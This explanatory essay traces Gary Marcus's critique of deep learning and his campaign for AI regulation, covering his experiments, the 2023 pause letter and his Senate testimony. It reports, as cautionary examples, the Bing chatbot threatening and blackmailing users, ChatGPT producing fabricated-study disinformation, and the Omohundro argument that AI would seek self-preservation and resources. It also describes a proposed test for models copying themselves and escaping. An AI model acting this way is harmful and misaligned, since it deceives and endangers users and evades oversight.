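# Gary Marcus: from deep-learning skeptic to campaigner for AI regulation

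## Marcus's case against deep learning and early views on AI risk

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University (NYU), has argued since the 1990s that neural networks alone are an unreliable basis for intelligence. Since 2023 he has also campaigned for governments to regulate AI. Marcus studied under the psychologist Steven Pinker at MIT, according to AAI Foresight's *Is Deep Learning Overhyped?* He later founded two companies. Uber bought the first, Geometric Intelligence, in 2016, and Marcus then launched Uber's AI laboratory (Joyner, 2017, *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian*). The second, Robust.AI, works on robotics. His books include *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), a technical study of neural networks, and *Rebooting AI* (2019), written with the NYU computer scientist Ernest Davis.

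Most of Marcus's criticism concerns deep learning, in which neural networks with many layers learn patterns from large amounts of data instead of following written rules. A large language model (LLM), the core of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network trained to predict text. Marcus favors neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, will need that combination.

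People who worry about AI disagree on how much weight to give existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The ethics camp prioritizes present harms, such as bias, labor abuses, surveillance and concentrated corporate power, while the safety camp prioritizes the risk of losing control of highly capable AI. Marcus's views are puzzling to both camps because he thinks AI is overrated yet still fears it. Part of the explanation is what he thinks neural networks get wrong.

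### The network that could not copy odd numbers

Marcus's central objection is that neural networks generalize well to cases near their training data and poorly to cases outside it. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) defines this distinction precisely for networks whose inputs are lists of features, each either on or off. The "training space" contains every input whose individual feature values all appeared in training, even if never in that combination. An input with a new feature value lies outside it. Generalizing within the space is roughly interpolation, and generalizing beyond it is extrapolation.

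In his test, a network had to copy its input, a simple task known in mathematics as the identity function, f(x) = x. Marcus wrote the inputs as binary numbers, which end in 0 if even and 1 if odd, and built a network with ten input units, ten output units and ten "hidden" units between them. The network mastered the task when he trained it on all 1,024 possible ten-digit patterns, but when he trained it only on even numbers, it failed on the odd ones. Given ten 1s, for example, it returned nine 1s and a 0. It still failed when Marcus varied the learning rate, the order of the examples, and the number of hidden units and layers.

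In *Relations between Variables*, the third chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, he reduced the problem to four digits:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1010 | 1010 |
| Training | 0100 | 0100 |
| Training | 1110 | 1110 |
| Training | 0000 | 0000 |
| Test, typical human answer | 1111 | 1111 |
| Test, typical network answer | 1111 | 1110 |

In decimal, the network turns 15 into 14. Marcus granted that this inference is legitimate. The last binary digit of the correct answer was 0 in every training example, so "the last digit is always 0" fits the data as well as "copy the input" does. He objected that people hardly ever draw the first conclusion, which makes the network a bad model of people.

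The cause lies in backpropagation, the standard training method, which compares the network's output with the right answer and nudges the strength, or weight, of each connection to shrink the error. For a connection running from unit *a* to output unit *j*, the rule is:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal of *j* × activation of *a*

error signal of *j* = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

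With a learning rate of 0.5 and an error signal of 0.1, the weight changes by 0.05 if unit *a* is on, with an activation of 1, and by 0 if it is off. The last input digit is off in every even number, so the weights on the connections leaving it never change from their random starting values. The last output unit's error signal depends only on its own target, which is always 0, and not on how well the other nine outputs copy, so it learns to output 0. The outputs share the hidden units, but Marcus found that this was not enough to transfer the copying rule to the last one.

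Failing to copy a digit matters because people constantly apply such open-ended rules. English speakers can add *-ing* to a verb they have never heard. Marcus and colleagues found something similar in seven-month-old infants, who listened for two minutes to made-up sentences such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". When they then heard new syllables, the infants attended longer to "wo fe fe", which broke the pattern, than to "wo fe wo", which kept it. Marcus concluded that the mind has some machinery for variables, which are placeholders like the *x* in algebra, and that this machinery works the same way whatever fills them.

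One natural objection is that the test was unfair, since the network's training had never included a 1 in the last position. Jeff Elman, a cognitive scientist whose sentence-predicting network was among Marcus's targets, made a version of this argument in his 1998 paper *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. He accepted that the failure was real but called it harmless, comparing the network to cats that were raised without seeing horizontal stripes and failed to develop neurons that respond to them. He added that infants come to an experiment with far more experience than a network does.

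Elman also showed a kind of generalization he considered more interesting. He trained a network on sentences in which "boy" never appeared as a direct object. After 10,000 training trials, the network nonetheless predicted "boy" as a possible object of "talk to", because "boy" had appeared in the same contexts as other words for people.

Marcus had an answer to each point. He had already trained a network to copy all ten digits, including the last, and then to reverse strings of digits using only even numbers. It still could not reverse odd numbers, even though it had by then seen many that ended in 1. As for "boy", he replied that Elman's network had stayed within its training space, on a task where many answers are acceptable, while copying requires a new output for every new input. Marcus seems to have been right on this narrow question. But his argument applies only outside the training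 space, and it leaves open how much of the world a large enough training set could cover.

Marcus also did not claim that every neural network must fail. A network that represents a whole number with a single unit can copy any number, given one connection with a weight of 1.0. "I am not an anti-connectionist," he wrote in *The Algebraic Mind*, using the older name for the neural-network approach to the mind, connectionism. He opposed one popular kind of network, which had little built-in structure and was trained by backpropagation.

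### From "only part" to "hitting a wall"

Deep learning took off in 2012, when neural networks that were much larger and had more layers than earlier ones began to win image-recognition contests. That November, in *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?*, Marcus (2012) argued in *The New Yorker* that deep learning was only part of what intelligent machines would need. He wrote that such techniques had no way to represent causal relationships and no obvious way to perform logical inferences, and that they were "likely to face challenges" in acquiring abstract ideas such as "sibling". He gave no date and did not call the obstacles permanent. The sibling example came from his earlier work. In 1998 he had argued that a well-known family-tree network built by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, could not infer "the sibling of Abel is Cain" from "the sibling of Cain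 is Abel" when both people were new to it.

Five years later, in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus (2018) expanded his criticism to ten problems. He argued that deep learning needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, and struggled with nested structure, open-ended inference and causation. It was opaque, made little use of existing knowledge and assumed a stable world. Its answers were not fully trustworthy, and engineers found it hard to build on. Marcus traced many of these faults to the training-space problem. Some of his best evidence came from other researchers. For instance, Robin Jia and Percy Liang had added a distracting sentence to passages that question-answering systems had to read, and average accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

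In the 2018 paper, Marcus predicted that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and warned that funding could collapse if prominent projects such as driverless cars disappointed. He qualified most of his ten complaints with the words "thus far", and he wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several. He made a stronger claim about common sense, writing that questions such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt lay essentially outside what deep learning was suited to. Chatbots now handle such questions easily.

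*Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* presented the case to a general audience in 2019. Marcus returned to the theme of trust in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a March 2022 essay in *Nautilus* that made him notorious among AI researchers. By then the argument had moved to scaling, which means improving AI with more data, more computing power and larger models. Researchers at OpenAI had reported in 2020 that language models improved predictably as they grew. Marcus replied that they had measured skill at predicting words, not comprehension, and that the so-called scaling laws were observed trends that might stop. He cited DeepMind research in which larger models gained little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper that found that size made models more fluent but no more trustworthy. He and Davis had also given GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the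 time, a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die.

The title of Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" was stronger than its text. Marcus wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits" and was "perhaps" nearing diminishing returns. In a later interview with *Communications of the ACM*, he described the essay as being about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That is a claim about what scaling can eventually achieve, but a wall suggests that progress is about to stop, and many readers took it that way when GPT-4 appeared a year later. Claims that deep learning is insufficient by itself are hard to refute when they include no date, since even very rapid progress is compatible with them.

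His best-known opponents were Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. The account of their views here comes mainly from Marcus, so it calls for some caution. In the *Nautilus* essay he recalled that the three had ended a 2015 article in *Nature* by calling for symbol manipulation to be replaced, whereas he wanted to reconcile it with deep learning. He added that Hinton had told European leaders that more money for symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake", like investing in combustion engines in the age of electric cars.

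According to Marcus's 2018 account, LeCun proposed fixing deep learning from within by training networks to predict the next frame of a video, which doesn't require anyone to label the data. Marcus thought this was useful but didn't think it would supply the variables he believed deep learning lacked. He also counted DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which combines neural networks with an older technique for searching through possible moves, as the kind of hybrid he wanted. If AlphaGo qualifies, the field was already building such hybrids, and the two sides disagreed less in practice than their statements suggested.

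### Existential risk before 2023

*The New Yorker* published Marcus's essay *Why We Should Think About the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* on October 24, 2013, and the Oxford Martin School, a research institute, has reposted the full text. The essay does not fit the common account that Marcus dismissed existential risk for years and then changed his mind in 2023. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI in under two decades, and Marcus thought it would take at least twice as long. But he also thought machines would probably surpass people at just about everything before the end of the century.

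Much of the essay weighs an argument that the writer James Barrat had taken from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The argument is that a sufficiently intelligent system with almost any goal will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both help it reach the goal, and that people may be in the way. Marcus objected that chess computers such as Deep Blue had not tried to acquire anything, so the drive did not seem to come automatically with skill. But he added that goals might change as machines grew smarter, and that once computers could reprogram and improve themselves, the risk of their outwitting people in a struggle for resources "cannot simply be dismissed". He also quoted, without rebuttal, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who held that a ban would only ensure that somebody else built the machines.

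Marcus had wanted to go further. In December 2014 he told Russ Roberts, host of the podcast EconTalk, that his editor had warned him off the subject because it would sound like science fiction and damage his reputation as a sober scientist. Marcus also said "I actually think we should be worried" in the exchange, which the blog Afflictor reproduces.

In a less alarmed essay for *The Wall Street Journal* that same month, *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet*, Marcus (2014) conceded that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had a point but put the existential threat many decades away. The trade magazine Electronic Design, in *Maybe it is time to fear the robots* (2014), read the essay as advice not to panic. Marcus told PBS that he was unsure whether people should be afraid, and that work on keeping robots from doing harm should start "sooner rather than later".

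Marcus sounded more dismissive of AI risk in some later pieces. In the 2018 paper, he remarked in passing that apocalyptic fears still seemed, "for now", the stuff of science fiction, and said his own largest fear was that AI research would get stuck on the wrong methods. In *Forget the Robot Apocalypse, Focus on Building More Useful AI*, a question-and-answer piece in Behavioral Scientist, he urged people to stop focusing on apocalyptic scenarios. Both remarks concern what deserves attention now, and neither withdraws his 2013 view that the long-run danger is real. But his emphasis had clearly shifted, and a reader who knew only the later pieces could fairly have concluded that he thought the whole subject was a distraction.

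Marcus also told Roberts on EconTalk why machines could be dangerous even if their abilities were overrated. He said the danger grows with the control people give them. A bug in a phone game crashes the phone, but a bug in a trading program had, as he remembered it, cost one company a hundred million dollars within minutes, and programs could already control trains. None of these programs needed to be intelligent to do damage. He expected people to give machines more and more control, with very little regulation and, in his view, no theory of what better regulation would look like.

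## The 2023 argument for caution and the pause letter

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks Marcus was warning that chatbots could flood the world with misinformation. He wrote in the Scientific American essay *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous* that large language models capture how people use words, not how the world works, and have no way to check whether a statement is true. The researcher Shawn Oakley had easily got ChatGPT to write vaccine disinformation that attributed an invented study, with invented statistics, to a real medical journal.

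Errors like these make a chatbot a poor source of medical advice, but they don't make it less useful for propaganda. Marcus pointed to a Russian propaganda method, the "Firehose of Falsehood", which relies on volume and confusion and doesn't require consistent stories. Russian troll farms had spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 US election, but by late 2022, according to Marcus, anyone could own a custom-trained language model for less than $500,000. He saw an early sign of trouble at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers because too many were wrong.

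In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Within about a week it had produced threats to harm and blackmail users, and messages urging Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, to leave his wife. Similar incidents had occurred months before the chatbot's public launch. In *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, an essay from late that month, Marcus and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, compared the chatbot's behavior with that of Tay, a 2016 chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after it began producing racist abuse. They thought competition between Microsoft and Google was now pushing both companies to release products without enough vetting.

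Marcus decided that February to spend most of his energy on the problem.

### The danger of "Mediocre AI"

In March, Geoffrey Hinton told CBS that it was reasonable to worry about losing control of machines that improve themselves. Marcus publicized Hinton's concern, and people who knew him as a skeptic asked whether he had changed his mind. Marcus replied in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, which he published shortly before the pause letter came out. His argument has four premises:

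1. The harm a system can do depends on its power, which often comes from access. A single fool with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world.
2. Current AI is unreliable, and its makers have little control over it.
3. People are giving it more access all the time. A startup called Adept.AI had just raised $350 million to let language models operate other software.
4. Criminals will use it too. The European police agency Europol had just warned that language models could help with fraud, impersonation and terrorist propaganda.

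Marcus concluded that AI could cause serious problems without being especially intelligent. He called this "MAI risk", for "Mediocre AI", and said it worried him more in the near term than superintelligent machines did. He also wanted people to treat language models as a dress rehearsal for future systems that might be harder to control.

The argument depends on Marcus's skepticism, since one of its premises is that AI is unreliable. Overconfidence adds to the danger, because people who overrate a system are likely to give it work that it can't do safely. In an interview with Marchese (2023), *How Do We Ensure an A.I. Future That Allows for Human Thriving?*, Marcus recalled Eliza, a program from the 1960s that only matched keywords, though some users confided in it as if it were a therapist. He thought people were making the same mistake with chatbots, and trusting them partly because they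 came from companies like Microsoft.

Some simple arithmetic shows why better technology might not solve the problem. The number of serious errors per day is the number of uses multiplied by the share of uses that go seriously wrong. The figures below are invented:

| | Uses per day | Serious errors | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 uses | 10,000 |
| After the system improves and spreads | 300 million | 1 in 20,000 uses | 15,000 |

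The error rate has halved, but use has tripled, so the total number of errors has risen by half. The total falls only if reliability improves faster than use grows.

The same figures also show a limit of the argument, because each use is now safer and the benefits may have tripled along with the uses. Critics kept reminding Marcus that society still has roads even though people die on them. He told Marchese that "we don't know" whether the benefits outweighed the harms. That uncertainty is a reason to find out before going further, but it doesn't show that the harms are greater.

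A bigger gap in the argument is that many small errors need not add up to a catastrophe. Fifteen thousand bad answers may hurt 15,000 people without causing a war. A catastrophe would require concentrated failures, such as the same model failing everywhere at once or one failure shutting down a power grid. Marcus's point about access partly covers such cases, but the risk then depends much more on what the system is connected to than on how many people chat with it.

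In the March essay, Marcus moved quickly from fraud and propaganda to the possibility that terrorists using language models might set off a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than Covid-19. Later in 2023 he gave a fuller scenario in *p(doom)*, named after the shorthand for a person's estimated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. In this scenario, criminals bet that the stock market will fall, then use AI to shut down the US power grid and the internet. The United States wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict escalates into war.

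Every step in that chain has to happen for the disaster to occur. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 10 chance that criminals make the attempt, and that each of the next three steps has a 1 in 10 chance if the one before it happens. The chance of all four happening is then 1 in 10,000. AI matters mostly in the attack itself, while the later steps depend on how governments behave. There may be many other routes to disaster, and Marcus did not claim to know the odds. He had suggested a figure of 1% on Twitter, which he called "just a thought experiment", adding that the true number was not zero.

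Marcus is right that being unable to estimate a risk doesn't make it small. He noted that nobody can put a precise number on the danger from synthetic biology either, and people still take precautions. But a government can't decide how cautious to be if it knows only that the risk is "not zero". Aryeh Englander, a graduate student whom Marcus quoted in the same essay, explained that people want a rough probability because a higher one justifies larger sacrifices.

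The "Mediocre AI" argument is strongest for misinformation, fraud and misplaced trust, and weaker for mass death. A propagandist can put up with mistakes, while somebody trying to make a pathogen mostly can't. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, cites 2022 research showing that a model built to design medicines could design new biochemical weapons instead. That model had no general intelligence, which supports Marcus's claim that AI risk is broader than AGI risk, but it was good at the one task it was built for.

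Marcus also warned of harm to individuals. He had predicted that the first chatbot-related suicide would occur in 2023, and when a Belgian man who had been talking to a chatbot died, CTech treated the death as fulfilling that prediction. This case alone can't establish what caused the death, but it raised a serious concern that didn't depend on superintelligence.

### Two ways to pause

Marcus had already proposed a pause in February, a month before the pause letter. In their essay, he and Rempel Garner wanted governments to halt the mass release of risky new AI systems until there was a framework for ensuring safety, while still allowing controlled research. They opposed letting the companies regulate themselves, since social media companies had often ignored the consequences of their products. They also rejected the psychologist Geoffrey Miller's suggestion to shut down AI research, because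 the technology might transform science and medicine.

Their model was drug regulation, in which a company tests a medicine on a few people and moves to larger trials only when the evidence supports it. Marcus later told Marchese that anyone who wanted to offer an AI system to, say, 100 million people should first have to make a safety case. OpenAI had published a list of GPT-4's risks, but Marcus thought it had not shown that the benefits outweighed them.

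The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and on governments to step in if they did not do so quickly. The letter is dated March 22 and was published about a week later with more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023). During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large amounts of computing power, watermarks to identify AI-generated material, and liability for harm.

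| | Marcus and Rempel Garner | Pause letter |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Mass release of risky new AI | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| What continues | Controlled research | Other AI research, and use of systems already on the market |
| For how long | Until a safety framework exists | At least six months |
| Who acts | Governments | Laboratories, or governments if laboratories refuse |

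Marcus's proposal follows more naturally from his argument than a training pause does. If the problem is unreliable AI in wide use, a halt to training would leave much of it in place, and companies could have kept connecting GPT-4 to other software throughout the six months. Marcus also had less reason than most signatories to fear the next model, since he doubted that scaling would lead to AGI. A pause makes more sense to someone who thinks a highly capable system could escape control in a laboratory before its release, which restrictions on deployment might do nothing to prevent.

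Because Marcus was skeptical of deep learning, he saw little downside to a training pause. Some opponents of the pause feared that China would build GPT-5 first and gain a decisive advantage. Marcus told Marchese that this was "fantasyland", since GPT-4 could not even play a decent game of chess.

The deployment pause had its own problems. Marcus and Rempel Garner did not specify what evidence would be enough to end it, or whether companies would have to withdraw chatbots that millions of people were already using. Drug trials usually test a particular treatment for a particular condition, whereas people use a chatbot for almost anything. A rule about mass release is also hard to enforce once people can copy a model. Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in November 2022, but Marcus himself had pointed out in Scientific American that the company had already published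 enough for others to reproduce it.

### Why Marcus signed anyway

Marcus announced his signature on the day the letter came out. He said he had not helped draft it and that there were "things to fuss over". For example, it was unclear how anyone could tell whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4 when OpenAI had not published GPT-4's architecture or training data. A few days later, the Future of Life Institute addressed the general question of how to measure a system's power, suggesting the amount of computation used in training. That is workable in principle, but setting the limit at GPT-4 would still require knowing how much computation OpenAI had used.

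Marcus supported what he called the spirit of the letter, which he took to be caution until people better understood the risks and benefits. Tech Policy Press quoted his remark to Reuters that "the letter isn't perfect, but the spirit is right".

The letter's description of AI was a more serious problem for Marcus. The letter said AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might replace them, but Marcus thought language models were a detour from the road to AGI. When critics, including many in the ethics camp, accused the letter of hype, he agreed in *The Open Letter Controversy* that the concern was legitimate. He did not think it weakened the case for reining in systems that companies were already releasing on an unprecedented scale.

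In early May, Marcus told a journalist that he didn't really think a pause would make a difference. He said he would have preferred a pause on deployment and had signed the letter mostly to align himself with the community of AI critics.

In his public defense of the letter, Marcus had also written that many signatories worried at least as much about short-term risks as about long-term ones, and that doing nothing was the most foolish option. He was impressed that people who were not natural allies had signed together. He and Yoshua Bengio both signed, despite a heated debate in 2019. When McCarty Carino (2023), in *Without AI regulation, the "information apocalypse" looms, expert says*, asked about his immediate concerns, Marcus began with the 2024 US election, which he expected to be a "train wreck" because fake news stories would be so easy to make. He agreed that malicious people worried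 him more than malicious machines.

These are good reasons to make a public statement, but weaker ones to demand this particular pause. Readers who saw Marcus's name under a warning about machines replacing humanity could reasonably have assumed he thought the danger was close.

Marcus wrote in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, "My beliefs have not in fact changed", and a few days later he repeated that language models were unreliable and not close to AGI, though they could still "rip apart our social fabric". His earlier statements mostly support him, since he told EconTalk in 2014 that machines become more dangerous as people give them more control. But he had opened the March essay by saying that Hinton had started to worry "and so have I". He still held the same opinion of the technology, but he clearly felt more urgency as companies put it into mass use.

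No six-month halt followed. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) in September that he had not expected companies to stop.

Other signatories had mixed motives too. For *Why They're Worried*, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but saw value in tech leaders saying publicly that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to get regulators' attention, and the neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies a justification for being cautious.

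A few signatories did fear extinction. James Koppel, who works on software quality, told the students that even a 1% chance of AI eradicating humanity would be enough reason not to build it. The study was a class paper, and only about a quarter of the people contacted took part. Those with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves, so the results don't establish how common such motives were among the tens of thousands who eventually signed. Still, they indicate that Marcus was far from alone, although the students don't name him among the participants.

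### The extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, two weeks after Marcus testified to the US Senate, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis among the signatories. Goudarzi (2023) put the number of signatories at more than 350.

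Marcus did not sign. He told Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, that he was not very concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete. He worried more about systems that people could not control well, which might do great damage without killing everyone.

He explained the distinction more fully in *p(doom)*. Extinction would require killing every person on earth, and he doubted that even nuclear war would do that. He thought a catastrophe, which he defined as an incident that kills perhaps 1% of the population, was much more likely. By his figures, that would be about ten times as deadly as Covid-19, which he said had killed roughly one person in a thousand. He admitted that his failure to imagine a route to extinction proved little, since people had once failed to imagine aircraft and nuclear weapons.

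On that reasoning, Marcus could have signed the extinction statement. It gave no probability or date, and he argued in the same essay that imprecise estimates were no excuse for inaction. But the statement covered only extinction risk, while the pause letter had also covered propaganda, liability and new regulators, all of which mattered to him. He was also suspicious of the signatories who were trying to build AGI themselves, and asked why they were working on it at all if they really believed in the existential risk.

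## What Marcus asks governments to do, from the Senate hearing to 2026

Marcus set out much of his policy program on May 16, 2023, when he testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. The other two witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. All three asked for regulation, and Senator Richard Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate for that. The witnesses disagreed about what the government should regulate and whether it needed a new agency.

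### Three proposals at one hearing

The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), includes Marcus's opening statement and his answers to questions. He made two main proposals in the statement. The first was to give independent scientists access to AI systems before their wide release, as part of a safety evaluation resembling a clinical trial. The second was a neutral international body for AI safety, similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which he said the world might eventually need. He didn't mention a federal agency in the statement.

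When Durbin asked which part of the government could handle the problem, Marcus said that several existing agencies could help, but that the country probably needed a cabinet-level organization because the risks were numerous and the technology was complicated and fast-moving. When Senator John Kennedy demanded specifics, Marcus asked for a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for medicines. He also wanted a "nimble monitoring agency" that could recall products after release, and more money for research on trustworthy AI.

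Altman's answer to Kennedy sounded similar. He wanted an agency to license powerful models, safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. But Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing in place as companies approached AGI, not for what current models could do.

Marcus's main concern was how many people a system reached. He wanted outside review of anything a company planned to offer to about 100 million people, which fits his view that even mediocre AI can be dangerous. His rule would have required a review of ChatGPT, which probably would not have needed a license under Altman's proposal.

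Montgomery wanted to regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. The riskiest uses would face the strictest rules, and companies would have to assess their impact. Senator Lindsey Graham asked all three witnesses whether they wanted a new agency. Altman and Marcus did, but Montgomery said "I don't think so". She later explained that she didn't want to delay action on current risks when existing regulators had authority. Senator Chris Coons objected that those regulators lacked resources and legal powers, and she agreed. She also told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialized agency.

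| | Marcus | Altman | Montgomery |
|---|---|---|---|
| New federal agency | Yes, probably at cabinet level | Yes | Preferably build on existing regulators |
| What triggers the strictest rules | Number of people reached | Capabilities of the model | Risk of the particular use |
| Licenses | Yes | Yes, above a threshold | Possibly, for some systems |
| Checks | Safety case and outside review | Safety tests and independent audits | Impact assessments for high-risk uses |
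| Pause | On mass deployment, until good safety cases exist | No fixed pause | Doubted that it was practical |

Hirono saw a problem with regulating AI according to how it is used. The same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, and its maker can't know in advance which a user will ask for. That is a good reason to review general-purpose systems as a whole, as Marcus and Altman proposed.

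### How the review would work

Marcus gave more detail on June 13, when he answered written questions from senators. Marcus (2023), in *Replies to Senate Queries*, and his answers at the hearing together describe a process with four steps:

1. A company that plans a large release submits a safety case, which explains the risks and why the benefits outweigh them. Small research projects need little more than registration.
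2. Outside experts examine the case. They can ask for more data or further safeguards, and they apply more scrutiny to larger releases.
3. If the case is good enough, the company gets a license. It must also watermark its system, so that investigators can trace any harm back to it.
4. After release, auditors check for problems such as bias and medical misinformation, and the agency can recall the product.

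Marcus suggested the FDA's organization chart as a starting point. A commissioner would run the agency, with directors for different kinds of AI, such as chatbots and driverless cars, or for different risks, such as cybercrime and market manipulation.

At the hearing he said that companies could first release a system to a million or ten million people, and so discover problems before it reached 100 million. Suppose that a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million, a figure invented for illustration, and that each user faces the same independent risk. The chance of at least one such case among *n* users is:

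1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

That is about 1% for a trial with 10,000 users, 63% for one with a million, and more than 99.99% for one with ten million. An immediate release to 100 million people would harm about 100 of them.

A trial like this helps only if somebody notices the harm and connects it with the chatbot. That is much harder when the harm is a gradual shift in political beliefs, one of the dangers Marcus emphasized to the senators. The number of users is also a poor measure of some other risks. Marcus told Hirono that Auto-GPT, an open-source program that gave a language model access to the internet and to computer code, frightened him. A criminal would need only one copy of such a program, so a rule based on user numbers might not cover it. Marcus's scheme therefore also needs a test of what a system can do, which would bring it closer to Altman's.

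Marcus never specified how much evidence would be enough, either here or for the deployment pause he had proposed in February. Examiners of a chatbot would have to weigh time saved for millions of office workers against false accusations or bad medical advice, with no common unit for comparing them. Marcus acknowledged that he was not an expert on designing agencies and that science did not yet have good tools for detecting misinformation. He was still writing about the lack of standards in May 2026, in a Fortune article with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques under a headline about 1,200 American AI bills and "no good test for any of them".

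Marcus argued that examiners need to know what data a company used to train its model. If the data already contained the test questions, a high score may show only that the model memorized the answers. Examiners can't tell how the model will handle something new unless they can inspect the data.

Large companies might also come to control the regulator. Marcus raised this danger at the hearing, warning that burdensome rules could keep out small competitors while "nothing really happens". Independent reviewers would help, but Senator Richard Blumenthal pointed out that companies would "run circles around" any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Altman worried that regulation would slow American industry and burden startups and open-source developers, and Marcus agreed. Requiring small projects only to register protects researchers, but it does less for a startup whose product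 suddenly becomes popular, because the full review would begin just as the company was trying to grow.

Marcus's most radical proposal was about copyright. In the written replies he recommended that companies train on copyrighted work only if its owner opted in, and pay for a license. After perhaps three years, any system that couldn't identify the sources of its output and compensate their creators would lose legal access to copyrighted material. Marcus conceded that no software could do this yet, and he wanted the deadline to encourage companies to develop it. The rule would therefore have pushed companies away from the opaque models he distrusted.

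### An international agency and the problem of China

A month before the hearing, Marcus and Anka Reuel, a computer science researcher at Stanford, argued in *The Economist* for global governance of AI. Their article, *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, proposed a "global, neutral, non-profit" International Agency for AI, which would work on policy and technical solutions with support from governments, companies, universities and nonprofits.

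CERN is a model for only part of that job, because it does research but has no power to inspect other laboratories. In *A CERN for AI and the global governance*, Marcus wrote that he had first proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, with medicine in mind, because some problems were too complex for individual laboratories and not profitable enough for large companies. Altman's preferred precedent at the hearing was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A research center mostly needs money, but a regulator also needs governments to accept decisions they dislike.

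When Durbin asked how an international body would get that authority, Marcus said the question was "probably over my pay grade". But he said companies had a reason to support one, because they wouldn't want to train a separate model for each of 190 countries. Altman suggested that the United States could use its influence over the supply of advanced chips to set standards that other countries would follow.

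Graham thought no global scheme would work without China, and Blumenthal warned that America's adversaries would not pause. Marcus replied that research should continue to keep pace with foreign rivals, and that he wanted to restrict only deployment on a massive scale. This is a fairly good answer, since a limit on how many Americans can use a new chatbot doesn't stop a laboratory from studying it. Still, companies expect popular products to pay for their research, so a long delay in releasing them could slow the research too.

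The libertarian Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* raised the opposite concern, that the agency would be too powerful. The think tank feared that governments would monitor how people used AI and punish unapproved uses. That is less likely under Marcus's proposal because he emphasizes reviewing products before release rather than policing users, but officials who decide what counts as misinformation would still have considerable power over speech.

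### *Taming Silicon Valley*

By 2024 Marcus was appealing to the public as well as to legislators. In *Taming Silicon Valley*, which MIT Press published that September, he makes eight suggestions for AI policy. According to Penguin Books Australia, they range "from data rights to layered AI oversight to meaningful tax reform", and the book ends with advice on how citizens can push for change. Kirkus Reviews, in a starred review, summarized the book's message as a call for firm regulation that only public pressure could bring about.

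Much of this repeated his Senate testimony, including his calls for new federal and global agencies and for holding companies liable for the harm they cause. His call for data rights broadened his earlier proposals on copyright. In *Taming Silicon Valley* (Marcus, 2024), he objected that companies had taken much of their training data without paying its creators. He also cited a *Time* investigation which found that a contractor for OpenAI had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to screen disturbing material.

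The book's economic proposals were new. At the hearing, Marcus had predicted that AGI would eventually replace a large share of human jobs, perhaps in 50 years, but had not offered a remedy. The book proposed tax reform and, according to a Publishers Weekly review quoted by Penguin Random House, suggested that the federal government consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, to support people who lose work to AI.

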